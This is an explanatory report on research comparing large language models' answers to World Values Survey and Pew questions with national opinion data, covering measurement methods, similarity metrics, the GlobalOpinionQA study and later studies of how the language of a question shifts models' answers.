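# How Consistent Chatbots' Opinions on Global Survey Questions Are Across Languages

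## How a chatbot's survey answers are compared with a country's

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. People ask chatbots for opinions as well as facts, in many languages. To study the opinions chatbots give, researchers take survey questions that pollsters have already asked people in dozens of countries, ask a model the same questions, and compare the answers. They can also translate a question, or name a country in the prompt (the text the model receives), and check whether the answer changes and which country's answers it moves toward.

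The studies disagree, sometimes directly, on whether asking a model a question in Russian, for example, brings its answer closer to the ones Russians give. Much of the disagreement comes from how each team obtained the model's answers and scored them against the survey, so this report explains those methods first.

### The surveys

The World Values Survey (WVS) covers social, political, economic and religious values. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart started it in 1981, and national teams have repeated it in waves since then. Most of the studies use Wave 7, from 2017 to 2022, as the human benchmark. The WVS requires a representative sample of 1,200 adults in most countries, 1,000 in countries of under two million people, and at least 1,500 in large and diverse ones such as China or Russia. Most interviews were face to face, but the American team used the web and the telephone. The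 WVS closed the wave in April 2024, when it added India and Uzbekistan, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*. Studies that use an earlier release therefore have no Indian respondents. Wave 8 began in January 2024, and the WVS planned to run it until 2026. Until researchers use its data, they are comparing current models with answers people gave as long ago as 2017.

In Question 34 of the World Values Survey, a typical item, interviewers ask whether employers "should give priority to people of this country over immigrants" when jobs are scarce. The master questionnaire has five answers, from "agree strongly" through "neither agree nor disagree" to "disagree strongly". Interviewers record "don't know" only if the respondent volunteers it, whereas a multiple-choice prompt for a model often lists it as an option. The International Household Survey Network's catalogue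 entry, *World Values Survey* (2024), lists only three answers for this item and gives unweighted results. In its American data, 43.7% of 2,596 respondents agreed, 33% disagreed and 23% did neither. A country's answer distribution is a list of percentages like this, one for each option.

The other main source is the Global Attitudes surveys of the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organization. They focus more on current affairs, including politics, the media, technology, and how people see other countries. The 2019 questionnaire was translated into more than 45 languages for 34 countries, according to the center's *Questionnaire Design and Translation*.

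The WVS and Pew both put a lot of work into translation. The WVS supplies its master questionnaire in English, Arabic, Russian and Spanish, and each national team must translate it into every language spoken by at least 15% of the population. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) explain in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* that the teams reuse old translations of questions from earlier waves so that a change in wording is not mistaken for a change in opinion. At Pew, a local agency translates the questionnaire, a second firm reviews the translation line by line, and the two work through their disagreements, with Pew's researchers settling any that remain. In back translation, an older check, a second translator puts the text back into English for comparison with the original. This can hide faults, because a good back translator can turn a stilted, over-literal translation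 into smooth English.

Pew Research Center's *How we translate survey questions to be fielded around the world* (2022) gives the example of a survey question in India about whether the respondent's children ever read scripture. The first Hindi version used a word for Hindu scriptures in particular, although Muslims and Christians were to answer it too, so the reviewer proposed a broader term. If the original word had stayed, a model might well have answered the Hindi question differently from the English one for reasons unrelated to Hindi speakers' opinions. Some teams that study models use the official questionnaires in each language. Others have a model translate the questions, and then they also need to check the quality of the translation.

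### Base models and tuned models

A base model is trained only to continue text. In this training, called pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous collection of writing and adjust it to give a higher probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. Given a survey question, a base model may produce an answer, more survey questions, or the start of a newspaper story about the survey. The probabilities it gives to the possible answers reflect how the writers in its training data tend to continue after such words. Liu and colleagues call this a statistical prior over human opinions.

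Instruction tuning further trains the base model on requests paired with suitable responses. The model learns to answer a question instead of continuing it, and to keep to a requested format, such as a single letter. The examples are mostly tasks like summarizing or explaining, but each was written by someone in a particular language, and the model can pick up any views the examples contain.

In preference tuning, raters compare two or more answers to the same request and mark the better one, and developers then train the model to make answers of the preferred kind more likely. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate model is trained to predict the raters' choices, and its predictions are used to score the model's answers during training. Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaces some of the human ratings with a model's judgments against a written list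 of principles. Both the raters and the principles can influence the model's opinions. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, studied a model whose pretraining text was mostly English and whose raters were mainly North Americans, though some of its principles encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States. Below, a "tuned model" is one that has gone through both kinds of tuning, as nearly all public chatbots have.

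### Getting an answer distribution out of a model

A country's answer distribution comes from counting how many people chose each answer. A model gives only one reply at a time, so researchers usually get percentages from it in one of three ways.

Option probabilities come directly from the model's next-token probabilities. Durmus and colleagues end their prompt mid-sentence, just after an opening bracket, so that the next token should be the letter of an option. The researcher then rescales the probabilities of A, B, C and so on to add up to one. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, request the twenty most likely tokens, keep those that are valid letters, and estimate a small probability for any missing option. This method takes little compute, which matters to them because they cover 2,420 demographic groups in 59 countries for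 every model and setting.

For base models, there is hardly any alternative to reading the probabilities of the option letters, because these models follow instructions too poorly for their written answers to be interpreted, as *Look at the Text* (2024) points out. For tuned models, some providers release no probabilities, and many release only those of the top few tokens, so an unpopular option may have no figure. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) describes this problem and a possible remedy, which is to restrict the model's output to the permitted options. A tuned model may also begin with "My answer is", in which case the probabilities of the letters in first position mean little. In one example from *Look at the Text*, the first-token probabilities of Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta, pointed to one option, but its written answer gave another.

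Repeated sampling is more like surveying a population: the researcher asks the model the same question many times and counts the answers. The result depends on the temperature, which sets how much randomness goes into choosing each token. Near zero, the model gives its most likely answer almost every time. The method needs no access to probabilities, but rare answers take many samples to find. An option with a probability of 1.35% turns up about once in 74 tries, and five tries can only yield shares in steps of 20 percentage points. Jian and colleagues checked their option probabilities against the model's text answers and found the two highly consistent in their setting.

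A verbalized distribution is a set of percentages that the model writes out itself. Liu and colleagues give the model five worked examples and then expect it to reply with percentages such as 31% for option 1 and 4% for option 2.

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared these approaches on the same questions, but replaced repeated sampling with a string of thirty answers written in one reply. The model had to reproduce the answers of a particular group, such as Republicans or the people of some country. Error was measured by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. GPT-4 had an error of 0.229 with written percentages, 0.278 with the thirty answers and 0.550 with option probabilities. The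 option probabilities were much worse than giving every option the same share, which would have scored 0.363. The paper also had the model flip a biased coin, with the bias stated in the prompt so that the model did not have to estimate it. The probabilities for "heads" were far from the stated figure, while the written percentages and the strings of thirty flips were close to it.

*SimBench* (2025) found the same for every tuned model it compared, and also that option probabilities work reasonably well for base models. But the review *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) cites a comparison of eight methods in which restricted generation, where the model can output only the permitted answers, did best overall on closed-ended political questions.

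These contests test how well a model reproduces the answers of a human group, where there is a correct distribution to recover. No such distribution exists for a model's default answer, the one it gives when the prompt names no country, person or point of view. A model that would choose "a good democracy" 99 times in 100 might still write 60% and 40% when asked for percentages, because it is then producing something like a forecast of how people answer. Neither figure is necessarily wrong, but a study that uses option probabilities will tend to find strong, narrow opinions, while one that uses verbalized distributions will tend to find milder opinions, closer to those of the public in almost any country.

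### Scoring the match

The two distributions then go into a formula for the distance between them, and one minus the distance is the similarity score. Durmus and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon distance. Write *p* for the model's shares and *q* for the country's, and take the midpoint *m* of the two for each option. Then

$$D_{JS}=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}},\qquad m_i=\frac{p_i+q_i}{2}.$$

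Each sum measures how far one distribution is from the midpoint. With base-2 logarithms, the distance ranges from 0 when the distributions are identical to 1 when they have no answers in common.

One question in the survey data is whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans, 48.67% of Turks and 83.08% of Russians chose it. Suppose for simplicity that everyone else chose democracy. The midpoint between the model and the Americans is then 21.3% for the economy and 78.7% for democracy. The model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from this midpoint is 0.267 bits and the Americans' is 0.145. The average of the two is 0.206, and its square root, 0.454, is the distance between the model and the Americans. The similarity score is one minus the distance, or about 0.55. For Russia, the divergences are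 0.694 and 0.512, the distance is 0.776 and the score is about 0.22. A country's overall score is its average over all the questions.

Other teams leave out the square root. Jian and colleagues use one minus the Jensen-Shannon *divergence*, which is the quantity under the root sign. Liu and colleagues use a different measure, the normalized Wasserstein distance, which for *N* options in order is

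$$D_W=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\left|\sum_{i\le k}p_i-\sum_{i\le k}q_i\right|.$$

One can picture it as the work of shifting one distribution into the shape of the other, where moving a share of the answers two options along costs twice as much as moving it one. Dividing by *N* − 1 keeps the result between 0 and 1. Here is the democracy question under all three rules:

| Similarity score | USA | Turkey | Russia |
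|---|---|---|---|
| One minus Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| One minus Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| One minus normalized Wasserstein distance | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.18 |

The order of the countries is the same in each row, but the numbers cannot be compared between rows, because identical answers can score 0.79 in one paper and 0.55 in another.

When a question has more than two options, the measures can also give substantively different results. Suppose everyone in a country answers "agree strongly" to question 34, which has five options. One model puts all its probability on "agree" and another puts all of it on "disagree strongly". The Jensen-Shannon distance is 1 for both, because neither model shares an answer with the country and the measure ignores the order of the options. The normalized Wasserstein distance is 0.25 for the first model, which is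 one step away, and 1 for the second, which is at the far end of the scale. Wasserstein distance is therefore clearly better for answers on a scale. For answers without an order, such as a choice among national goals, the steps between options mean nothing, and *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) uses total variation distance instead.

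The Wasserstein measure has its own drawback: it can give a high score to a model that shows no preference among the options. If a country's answers split 10%, 40%, 40%, 10% over a four-point scale and a model gives each option 25%, the model scores 0.90, compared with 0.73 using the Jensen-Shannon distance. A high Wasserstein score is therefore only weak evidence of shared opinions unless it is compared with a baseline.

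### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Studies in this field use much the same materials to answer different questions, and their headlines can sound like contradictions when they are not.

Cross-language consistency measures how closely a model's answers to the same questions agree across languages. It compares only the model's own answers in English, Russian and Turkish, so it needs no survey data. A model's answers also vary when a researcher repeats a question in one language, so the consistency figure means little unless it is compared with that variation.

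Researchers can find the country whose answers are closest to a chatbot's by computing a similarity score for every country and ranking them. This ranking can be made from English prompts alone, but even the top-ranked country's answers may be very different from the chatbot's.

Does a language cue, meaning a change in the language of the question and nothing else, move the answers toward the people who speak that language? Wedgwood and colleagues have a clean way to express this. Let *B* be the model's answer in English, *R* its answer after the cue, and *H* the answers of the matching population. Then

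$$\text{size of the shift}=d(R,B),\qquad \text{directional alignment}=d(B,H)-d(R,H).$$

Directional alignment is positive if the cue moved the model's answers closer to the population's and negative if it moved them further away. The size of the shift is reported separately, because an answer can change a lot without getting closer to any population's.

An invented example shows how the three come apart. The question has two options, and the figures are the percentages choosing "agree".

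| Language of the question | Model | Speakers of that language | Gap to speakers with the English answer | Gap to speakers with this answer | Directional alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60 | 65 | 5 | 5 | – |
| Language B | 45 | 80 | 20 | 35 | −15 |
| Language C | 30 | 75 | 15 | 45 | −30 |
| Language D | 50 | 70 | 10 | 20 | −10 |

This model is inconsistent, with an answer that ranges from 30% to 60% depending on the language. But every change moves the answer away from all four populations, including the speakers of the new language, and English speakers are the nearest population in every language. Readers told only about the inconsistency might think the model adapts to its users, while those told only that English speakers are always nearest might think it holds one English-speaking view throughout.

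A model's answers can also move toward a country's without that country becoming the closest match. Suppose a Russian prompt raises a model's similarity to Russia from 0.40 to 0.50 while its similarity to the United States stays at 0.60. The prompt has worked by the standard of directional alignment, but not by the stricter standard of whether Russia has become the closest country.

The comparison also depends on who counts as a language's speakers. For questions in Arabic, Wedgwood and colleagues pool WVS respondents from Egypt, Jordan and Morocco who were interviewed in Arabic. Liu and colleagues compare a model's answers in Chinese with China's and its answers in German with Germany's. English and Spanish are each spoken in countries with quite different opinions, so a model's answers in Spanish could move closer to Mexico's and further from Argentina's at the same time.

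Three patterns are possible. A model may express the same views in every language, in which case directional alignment is close to zero and the same countries top the ranking each time. It may have language-specific defaults that match the speakers, so that its answers differ between languages about as much as the populations do and directional alignment is positive. Or its language-specific defaults may match nobody, as in the invented table, and directional alignment is near zero or negative. A single model can show one pattern on religion and another on immigration, and averaging over hundreds of questions will obscure the difference. Only questions that divide countries can distinguish a model with one view from a model that matches its speakers, because both produce the same data where people in every country give nearly the same answer.

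## The GlobalOpinionQA experiment of 2023

In June 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published the study that gave this field its usual dataset and experiments. Its lead author, Esin Durmus, had already worked on a similar study of the United States. That study, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), used American opinion polls on topics from abortion to automation to compare language models' answers with those of 60 demographic groups. The Anthropic study compared models' answers with those of people in different countries instead, and also tried changing the language of the question or naming a country in it.

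### The questions and the model

GlobalOpinionQA contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from wave 7 of the World Values Survey. For each question, it lists the answer options and the percentage of people in each country who chose each one (Anthropic, *Dataset Card for GlobalOpinionQA*, 2023). The text is only in English, so testing another language requires a translation. The researchers had their model sort the questions into 17 topics, and most fell under "Politics and policy" or "Regions and countries".

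Pew supplies 86% of the questions, so a score averaged over the whole dataset mainly reflects current affairs. The two surveys also cover different countries, and Pew changes its list of countries from year to year. A country's score can only use questions asked there, so two countries' scores may be based on rather different sets of questions.

The study tested one model, which the paper does not name. As described above, its training text was mostly English and its raters were mainly North American, with demographics that roughly matched the US census. Some of the written principles used to tune it came from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Durmus and colleagues write that they could not tell in advance how this mixture would affect the model's answers.

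### Three ways of asking

In the default condition, the model received the survey question as written, with the unfinished reply described above, which forced it to choose an answer. When the researchers let the model write freely, it sometimes picked an option and then took it back. For example, when asked how satisfied it was with the way democracy was working "in our country", it chose "somewhat satisfied" and added that it was an AI system and had no real opinion.

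The country cue was a request, placed before the question, to say how someone from a particular country would answer it. The experiment used six countries, and the maps and examples in the paper cover China, Russia and Turkey. With the cue, the model is asked to predict other people's answers, whereas with the default prompt it is asked for its own choice, so a different answer does not necessarily mean that its opinion has changed.

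For the language cue, the researchers asked the questions in Russian, Chinese and Turkish. Many of the questions had no human translation, so the model translated them. The researchers checked its general translation ability with BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how many short runs of words a translation shares with a human one. It scored 36.78 in Russian, 33.68 in Turkish and 31.68 in Chinese, which they took to mean that its translations were generally understandable. Native speakers among the authors then rated 100 of the translated questions from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), giving averages of 4.84 for Russian, 4.88 for Turkish and 4.62 for Chinese.

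Models sometimes favor an option because of its position in the list, so the team also shuffled the order of the options. The main conclusions stayed largely the same.

### What the three conditions showed

By default, the model's answers were closest to those of the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Naming China or Russia in the question made the answers most similar to that country's. Changing the language did not have this effect. Answers to questions in Russian were still closer to those of the United States, Canada and some European countries than to Russia's.

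According to the paper's abstract, the answers "do not necessarily become the most similar" to those of the language's speakers, while the results section states that they do not become *more* similar. The second claim is stronger, and the Russian example supports only the first, since the answers could have moved some way toward Russia's and still been closer to America's. The paper maps the country scores but does not list them in a table, so readers cannot calculate the directional alignment. It also does not report cross-language consistency. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that this model took on Russian opinions when addressed in Russian, but it leaves open whether the model expressed the same views in all four languages. Later experiments have tested the language cue on more models and in more languages.

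Durmus and colleagues suggest that the Western default is probably due to the English training text and the English-language ratings. This is plausible, but they tested only one model and had nothing to compare it with. Their only comparison, reported in a footnote, varied the amount of preference tuning, because earlier research had found that this could substantially change a model's apparent personality, politics and social biases. They were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the answers resembled, and reported the main results for a single, fixed amount.

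That would fit with the idea that the resemblance to Western countries comes mostly from pretraining. But the footnote gives no figures and covers only which countries the answers resemble. According to another footnote, tuned models tend to spread their probability less evenly over the options than pretrained ones do. Tuning could make a model's opinions much narrower without changing which countries rank highest. Other researchers have since used the dataset to compare models before and after tuning.

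### Sex between unmarried adults

One of the Pew questions is whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. By default, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8% and "depends on the situation" 67.3%. When asked how someone from Russia would answer, it gave "morally unacceptable" 73.9% and "morally acceptable" 0.5%. In the survey, about 31% of Russians chose "unacceptable" and 42.1% chose "acceptable". The model's written answer described Russians as holding conservative views on sexuality, and cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christian morality.

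About 31% of Americans chose "unacceptable" too. The full results, in Pew Research Center's *Morality Interactive Topline Results* (2014), come from a survey in spring 2013:

| Answer | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Morally acceptable | 40% | 29% |
| Morally unacceptable | 30% | 30% |
| Not a moral issue | 10% | 36% |
| Depends on the situation (only if volunteered) | 15% | 1% |
| Don't know or refused | 4% | 3% |

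(Leaving out the last row gives the slightly higher figures in GlobalOpinionQA.) Russians were no more likely than Americans to condemn sex outside marriage, and more likely to call it acceptable. The two countries differed mainly in how many people considered it a moral question, and the model's explanation left this out.

The table also explains part of the model's odd default. Pew's interviewers recorded "depends on the situation" only when a respondent volunteered it, but the model received it as an ordinary fourth option. This difference in format accounts for some of the gap between the model's answers and the public's, in Russia or anywhere else.

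Naming Russia in the prompt probably brought the model's answer closer to Russian respondents' answers. The paper's text gives two of the four probabilities under each prompt, which is enough to calculate a range for the similarity score (one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance). The score was between 0.29 and 0.47 by default and between 0.40 and 0.49 with Russia named, depending on how the remaining probability was divided. The model assigned almost no probability to condemning unmarried sex by default and far too much with Russia named, so a small gain in similarity can come from replacing one large error with another.

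### The stereotyping objection

Durmus and colleagues suspected that the model had seen too little text from some countries and had learned only superficial associations. They therefore did not treat the success of the country cue as evidence that the model understood other countries.

Several of the paper's other examples support this. By default, the model mostly agreed that people are better off in a free market economy, even though some are rich and some are poor. When the prompt named Turkey, it mostly disagreed, citing Turkish worries about inequality, although a majority of Turks in the survey agreed. Asked how important it is for women to have the same rights as men, it answered "very important" by default but "not too important" for a Russian, saying that Russia is conservative and male-dominated. When the prompt named China, its answer on whether the US government respects the personal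 freedoms of its people changed from "yes" to "no", which was no closer to the Chinese respondents' answers. The first reason it gave was China's own censorship, although it acknowledged that this would make the United States look freer by comparison.

But stereotypes about a country are sometimes right. The model predicted that a Russian would want the government to be able to prevent sexually explicit statements in public. Only 16% of Russians would allow such statements, compared with 52% of Americans, according to Pew Research Center's *Broad Support for Fundamental Democratic Principles*. With enough questions like this one, a model that relies on stereotypes will raise its average similarity to Russians while badly misjudging them on particular subjects. This may be why the country cue looked successful on the maps but poor in many of the examples.

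A lopsided distribution is not enough to show stereotyping, which weakens one part of the objection. The prompt asks what "someone" from a country would answer, and the best guess about one unknown person is the most common answer. A model that puts nearly all its probability on that answer may be following the request. Meister and colleagues also found that the option probabilities of a tuned model are a poor guide to the spread of opinion. But guessing the most common answer would not explain the Russian answer on unmarried sex, because the most common answer in the survey was "acceptable".

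### Calls for violent protest

Durmus and colleagues used a question about free speech to show how the two cues differ. Pew Research Center had asked it in spring 2015 in a survey of 40,786 people in 38 nations (*Global Support for Principle of Free Expression*, 2015). Respondents chose whether people should be able to make certain kinds of statements in public, including calls for violent protests, or whether the government should be able to prevent them in some circumstances.

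When asked in English how someone from Turkey would answer, the model chose government prevention. Its explanation cited Turkey's weak protections for speech, its history of unrest, President Erdoğan's control over the media and a general deference to authority. When given the question itself in Turkish, the model answered that people should be able to say these things. Its explanation was that free expression is a basic human right and that a government could use such limits to silence its opponents. In the survey, 57% of Turks chose government prevention and 24% would have allowed such statements, so the model matched the more common Turkish answer only when asked in English how someone from Turkey would respond.

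The model's answer looks more like a general principle of free speech, applied without much attention to the case, than an American opinion expressed in Turkish. In the survey, only 44% of Americans, 29% of Canadians, 22% of people in the UK and 11% of Germans would allow calls for violent protest. Poland was more permissive, at 60%. Part of the model's argument was about the right to express one's views peacefully, although the question was about calls for violent protest.

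The translation may also have affected the answer. In English, both options are about what should be possible. In the model's Turkish version, people "should be able to" say these things but the government "can" prevent them, so the second option could be read as a statement of fact rather than of what is right. The Turkish also presents calls for violent protest as one example of the things in question, when they were the whole subject. Small faults like these are easy to miss when the average rating is high, and there is no way to know whether they changed the answer.

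A more basic problem is that only the Turkish prompt asks for the model's own choice, so a model with exactly the same views in every language could give both answers. Testing whether Turkish made a difference would require the model's default answer in English, which the paper does not print for this question. The same is true of its other two examples of this kind. When the question was whom to trust most to stop the killing of innocent people in another country, the model chose Russia when asked in English about a Russian, and the United States when asked in Russian. When the question was how important a wealthy family is for getting ahead, from 0 to 10, it chose 4 when asked in English about a Turk and 0 when asked in Turkish. The three pairs show that asking in a country's language can produce a different answer from asking about someone from that country, but they cannot show how much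 the language changed the model's answers.

### Limits, and which of them later work removed

Durmus and colleagues acknowledged the study's limits. They tested one model and compared its answers with national averages, which hide disagreement within each country. They also used surveys designed for people, so it is uncertain what a model's answers measure.

The question about democracy "in our country" illustrates the last problem. A Turk who answers it has Turkey in mind, but a model has no country. Translating the question into Turkish may lead the model to answer about Turkey, so its answer could change even if its standards for a democracy stay the same. GlobalOpinionQA is more exposed to this problem than a dataset about family life or religion would be, because so many of its questions are about politics and particular countries.

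Later researchers have removed the first limit by testing many more models. Some have also looked beyond national averages, as Jian and colleagues did with 2,420 demographic groups. The problem of using human surveys has been harder to solve, and two studies from 2026 address it in different ways.

Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, put 55 of the World Values Survey questions in GlobalOpinionQA, mostly ones that divide countries sharply, to the newer Claude Sonnet 4. He asked each question directly and also rewrote it as a request for advice. For example, the question of whether homosexuality is justifiable became a message from a parent whose 19-year-old son had just come out. Some versions began by saying that the user was writing from a particular country. A Claude model then placed each piece of advice on the original survey scale, and a human rater who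 checked 40 of these placements agreed closely with them.

Naming the user's country made little difference. Across 11 countries with survey data, the position of the advice changed in 138 of 545 combinations of question and country, and 83 of those changes were toward the country's average. This is compatible with the strong effect of the country cue in 2023, because a user who mentions living in Egypt has not asked what Egyptians think, and a model can predict what most Egyptians would say without recommending it. Pourdavood used national averages, so his study still has the second limit, though it eases the third.

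Anthropic returned to the subject of language in July 2026 in *Claude's values across models and languages*, with Durmus again among the authors. The study uses 309,815 real conversations with three Claude models in 20 languages instead of survey questions. The researchers had Claude label the values expressed in each reply, and controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. Claude's replies leaned most toward warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and most toward rigor, such as correcting details and asking for evidence, in English and Russian. This is evidence from ordinary use that Claude treats similar requests differently in different languages. But the study has no matching data on Hindi or Russian speakers, so it doesn't show whether Claude's replies in those languages are any closer to their speakers' values.

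## Studies that change only the language of the question

In the 2023 experiment, asking one model questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make its answers most similar to those of speakers of that language. Two later studies made the same change with more models and languages. Liu and colleagues (AAAI 2026) had models estimate percentages for questions from the official World Values Survey translations. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) had models make up the replies of ten people.

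### Official questionnaires in eight languages

Liu and colleagues kept 144 of the 259 questions in wave 7. They dropped questions with a correct answer, questions about the respondent's past year, and questions that assume a nationality, such as how risky it is to take a bribe "in this country". Dropping this last group avoids most of the trouble with the 2023 question about democracy "in our country".

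They chose only countries where the WVS used a single language. They excluded Singapore, for example, because respondents there may have seen the questionnaire in Chinese, English or Malay. That left ten countries and eight languages, with Spanish used for Argentina, Chile and Uruguay.

The language cue applied to the whole prompt, which consisted of instructions, five worked examples and the question. GPT-4 translated the instructions and the researchers checked them, while the questions and examples came from the official questionnaires. This makes translation faults like those in the 2023 Turkish example less likely. The paper's text mentions seven models, but its tables show eight tuned models: Aya 23, Llama 3, Qwen2.5, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1.

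The instructions tell the model to give percentages based on its understanding of "how humans may respond", which calls for a forecast, whereas the 2023 default prompt asked for the model's own choice. When the prompt is in Vietnamese, the obvious group to forecast is Vietnamese people. If the score rises, the language has affected whose answers the model predicts, but it has not necessarily affected the model's own answers.

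### How far the answers moved

Matching the language to the country raised the similarity score in over 82% of 240 cases, which covered eight models, ten countries and three English prompts as starting points. The first prompt did not name a country. The second included an instruction to pretend to be a member of the target country, and the third added the country's real percentages for five example questions to that instruction.

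Only the first starting point tests a language cue alone. There, the score rose in 64 of 80 cases, or 80%, so the other two starting points did not inflate the overall count much. The scores below are averages over the eight models, using one minus the normalized Wasserstein distance:

| Country | Asked in English | Asked in the country's language | Gain | Models that gained (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
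| Vietnam | 0.8093 | 0.8370 | 0.0277 | 8 |
| China | 0.8124 | 0.8365 | 0.0241 | 8 |
| Japan | 0.8417 | 0.8643 | 0.0226 | 8 |
| Germany | 0.8408 | 0.8608 | 0.0200 | 7 |
| Russia | 0.8593 | 0.8772 | 0.0179 | 6 |
| Brazil | 0.8544 | 0.8704 | 0.0160 | 7 |
| South Korea | 0.8458 | 0.8536 | 0.0078 | 6 |
| Argentina | 0.8597 | 0.8674 | 0.0077 | 6 |
| Chile | 0.8810 | 0.8874 | 0.0064 | 5 |
| Uruguay | 0.8633 | 0.8640 | 0.0007 | 3 |

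Every average rose, though many of the individual gains were too small to distinguish from chance. In the paper's t-tests, 28 of the 80 results were significant at the 5% level, and none of those 28 was a decrease, although 16 of the 80 results were.

The three Spanish-speaking countries are at the bottom of the table. Liu and colleagues suggest that a Spanish prompt may draw out an average opinion of the Spanish-speaking world rather than one country's opinion. This is plausible, but they did not test it by comparing the answers with a pooled Spanish-speaking population. The answers to English prompts also matched Chile more closely than they matched any of the other nine countries, which left less room for improvement there.

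The gain also depended heavily on the model. DeepSeek-V3 (0.037 on average), GPT-4 (0.026) and DeepSeek-R1 (0.019) gained in all ten countries. Aya 23 and GPT-3.5 Turbo gained only about 0.003. GPT-5, the newest of the eight, gained 0.009 on average, but its score fell slightly in four countries, including Germany (from 0.8826 to 0.8801).

GPT-5 had the highest English score in nine of the ten countries, but its score for Germany still had room to improve. Telling it in English to pretend to be German raised that score to 0.9129, an improvement that asking in German did not produce.

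Smaller models did not show a steady pattern either. The researchers tested six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Asking in Chinese lowered the match with China for the two smallest models and raised it for the other four. Asking in German raised the match with Germany for the 3-billion and 72-billion models but lowered it for the two sizes in between. The researchers conclude that asking in a country's language works better on larger models, which fits the Chinese results much better than the German ones.

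### Adding the language to other cues

According to the paper's abstract, language steers models more effectively than existing methods. The tables support this more for combinations of cues than for language alone. For China, the average was 0.8365 with the language cue and 0.8357 with the English instruction to pretend to be Chinese. For Germany, the averages were 0.8608 and 0.8607. English prompts that also supplied real survey percentages did better than the language cue alone in eight of the ten countries.

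Combining the cues usually helped. When the model was already told to pretend to be Chinese, switching to Chinese raised the average from 0.8357 to 0.8593. The equivalent switch for Germany raised it from 0.8607 to 0.8771. When the prompt also included survey examples, the language change raised the average from 0.8601 to 0.8771 for China and from 0.8576 to 0.8903 for Germany.

For most of the models, changing the language produced nearly as large a gain when the prompt named the country as when it did not. This suggests that the language does more than reveal which country the question is about, and the models may associate different opinions with text in different languages. GPT-5's results are more consistent with the language only revealing the country. With the country named, the language added 0.0026 for China and 0.0001 for Germany, though it still added over 0.02 for Japan and Vietnam.

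### Ten imagined respondents

To get closer to ordinary use than a multiple-choice survey, Rystrøm and colleagues asked a model to imagine interviewing ten people about a topic and write down what each one said. The prompts did not mention a country. They wrote the prompts in English, had GPT-3.5 Turbo translate them into Danish, Dutch and Portuguese, and checked the translations by hand.

The nine models were instruction-tuned and came from three families: Google's Gemma, with 2 to 27 billion parameters; OLMo, from the research institute AI2, with 7 to 32 billion; and successive OpenAI models. The researchers also tried Llama and Mistral models, but these either failed to follow the instructions or always replied in English. They collected 300 replies from each model in each language, of which 111 to 299 were usable.

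Their score works in three steps:

1. A second model, GPT-4.1 mini, labels each imagined reply as for, against or neither. If seven people are for, one is against and two are neither, the model's support for the topic is 7/8, or 0.875. The researchers labeled 200 statements themselves and agreed with GPT-4.1 mini on 91% of them.
2. For the human side, they reduce each survey question to for or against and take the weighted share of people in favor. The data come from the joint World Values Survey and European Values Study, which together cover 92 countries.
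3. They compute the Spearman rank correlation between the two lists of topics. It is 1 if the model and the population put the topics in the same order, from most to least supported, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

This measures something different from the similarity scores above. A model that understates support for every topic by 20 percentage points still gets a perfect 1, because the order has not changed. Most countries also rank the topics in similar ways. The correlations between the surveyed countries in the study are all positive and mostly between 0.7 and 0.95. The highest fit for any model was around 0.7, so even the best match was about as loose as that between two fairly dissimilar countries. (The comparison is rough, because the country figures are Pearson correlations, which use the percentages themselves.)

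### Language skill and self-consistency

One might expect a model that is better at Danish to give answers more like those of Danes. Rystrøm and colleagues tested this with a regression, which estimates how the fit changes with one factor while the others stay fixed. In simplified form,

$$\text{fit}=\alpha_{\text{model}}+\beta_{\text{language}}\times\text{self-consistency}+\gamma_{\text{family, language}}\times\text{language skill}+\text{error}.$$

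The term α gives each model its own starting level. Language skill is the model's performance on standard tests in that language. A positive γ means more skilled models in a family fit the population better.

| Family | Danish | Dutch | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | positive | positive | positive | positive |
| OLMo | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.068 (not significant) | 0.008 (not significant) |
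| OpenAI | 0.053 (not significant) | 0.049 (not significant) | −0.24 | −0.30 |

Greater language skill was associated with a better fit in every language for Gemma, in two for OLMo and in none for OpenAI, whose more skilled models fit worse in English and Portuguese. The authors suggest that better language skill may help a weak model follow the instructions, but that past some threshold the preferences of developers and raters may matter more. The nine models are split among three families, so each estimate rests on very few levels of skill, and the differences between families could easily come from peculiarities of single models.

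Self-consistency was a more reliable predictor. The researchers measured it by correlating a model's support for topics in one set of replies with its support for the same topics in another, then correcting for labeling errors. They repeatedly resampled the survey respondents to get a human range of 0.66 to 0.84. The models generally scored lower, even in English, and the gap was larger in the other languages.

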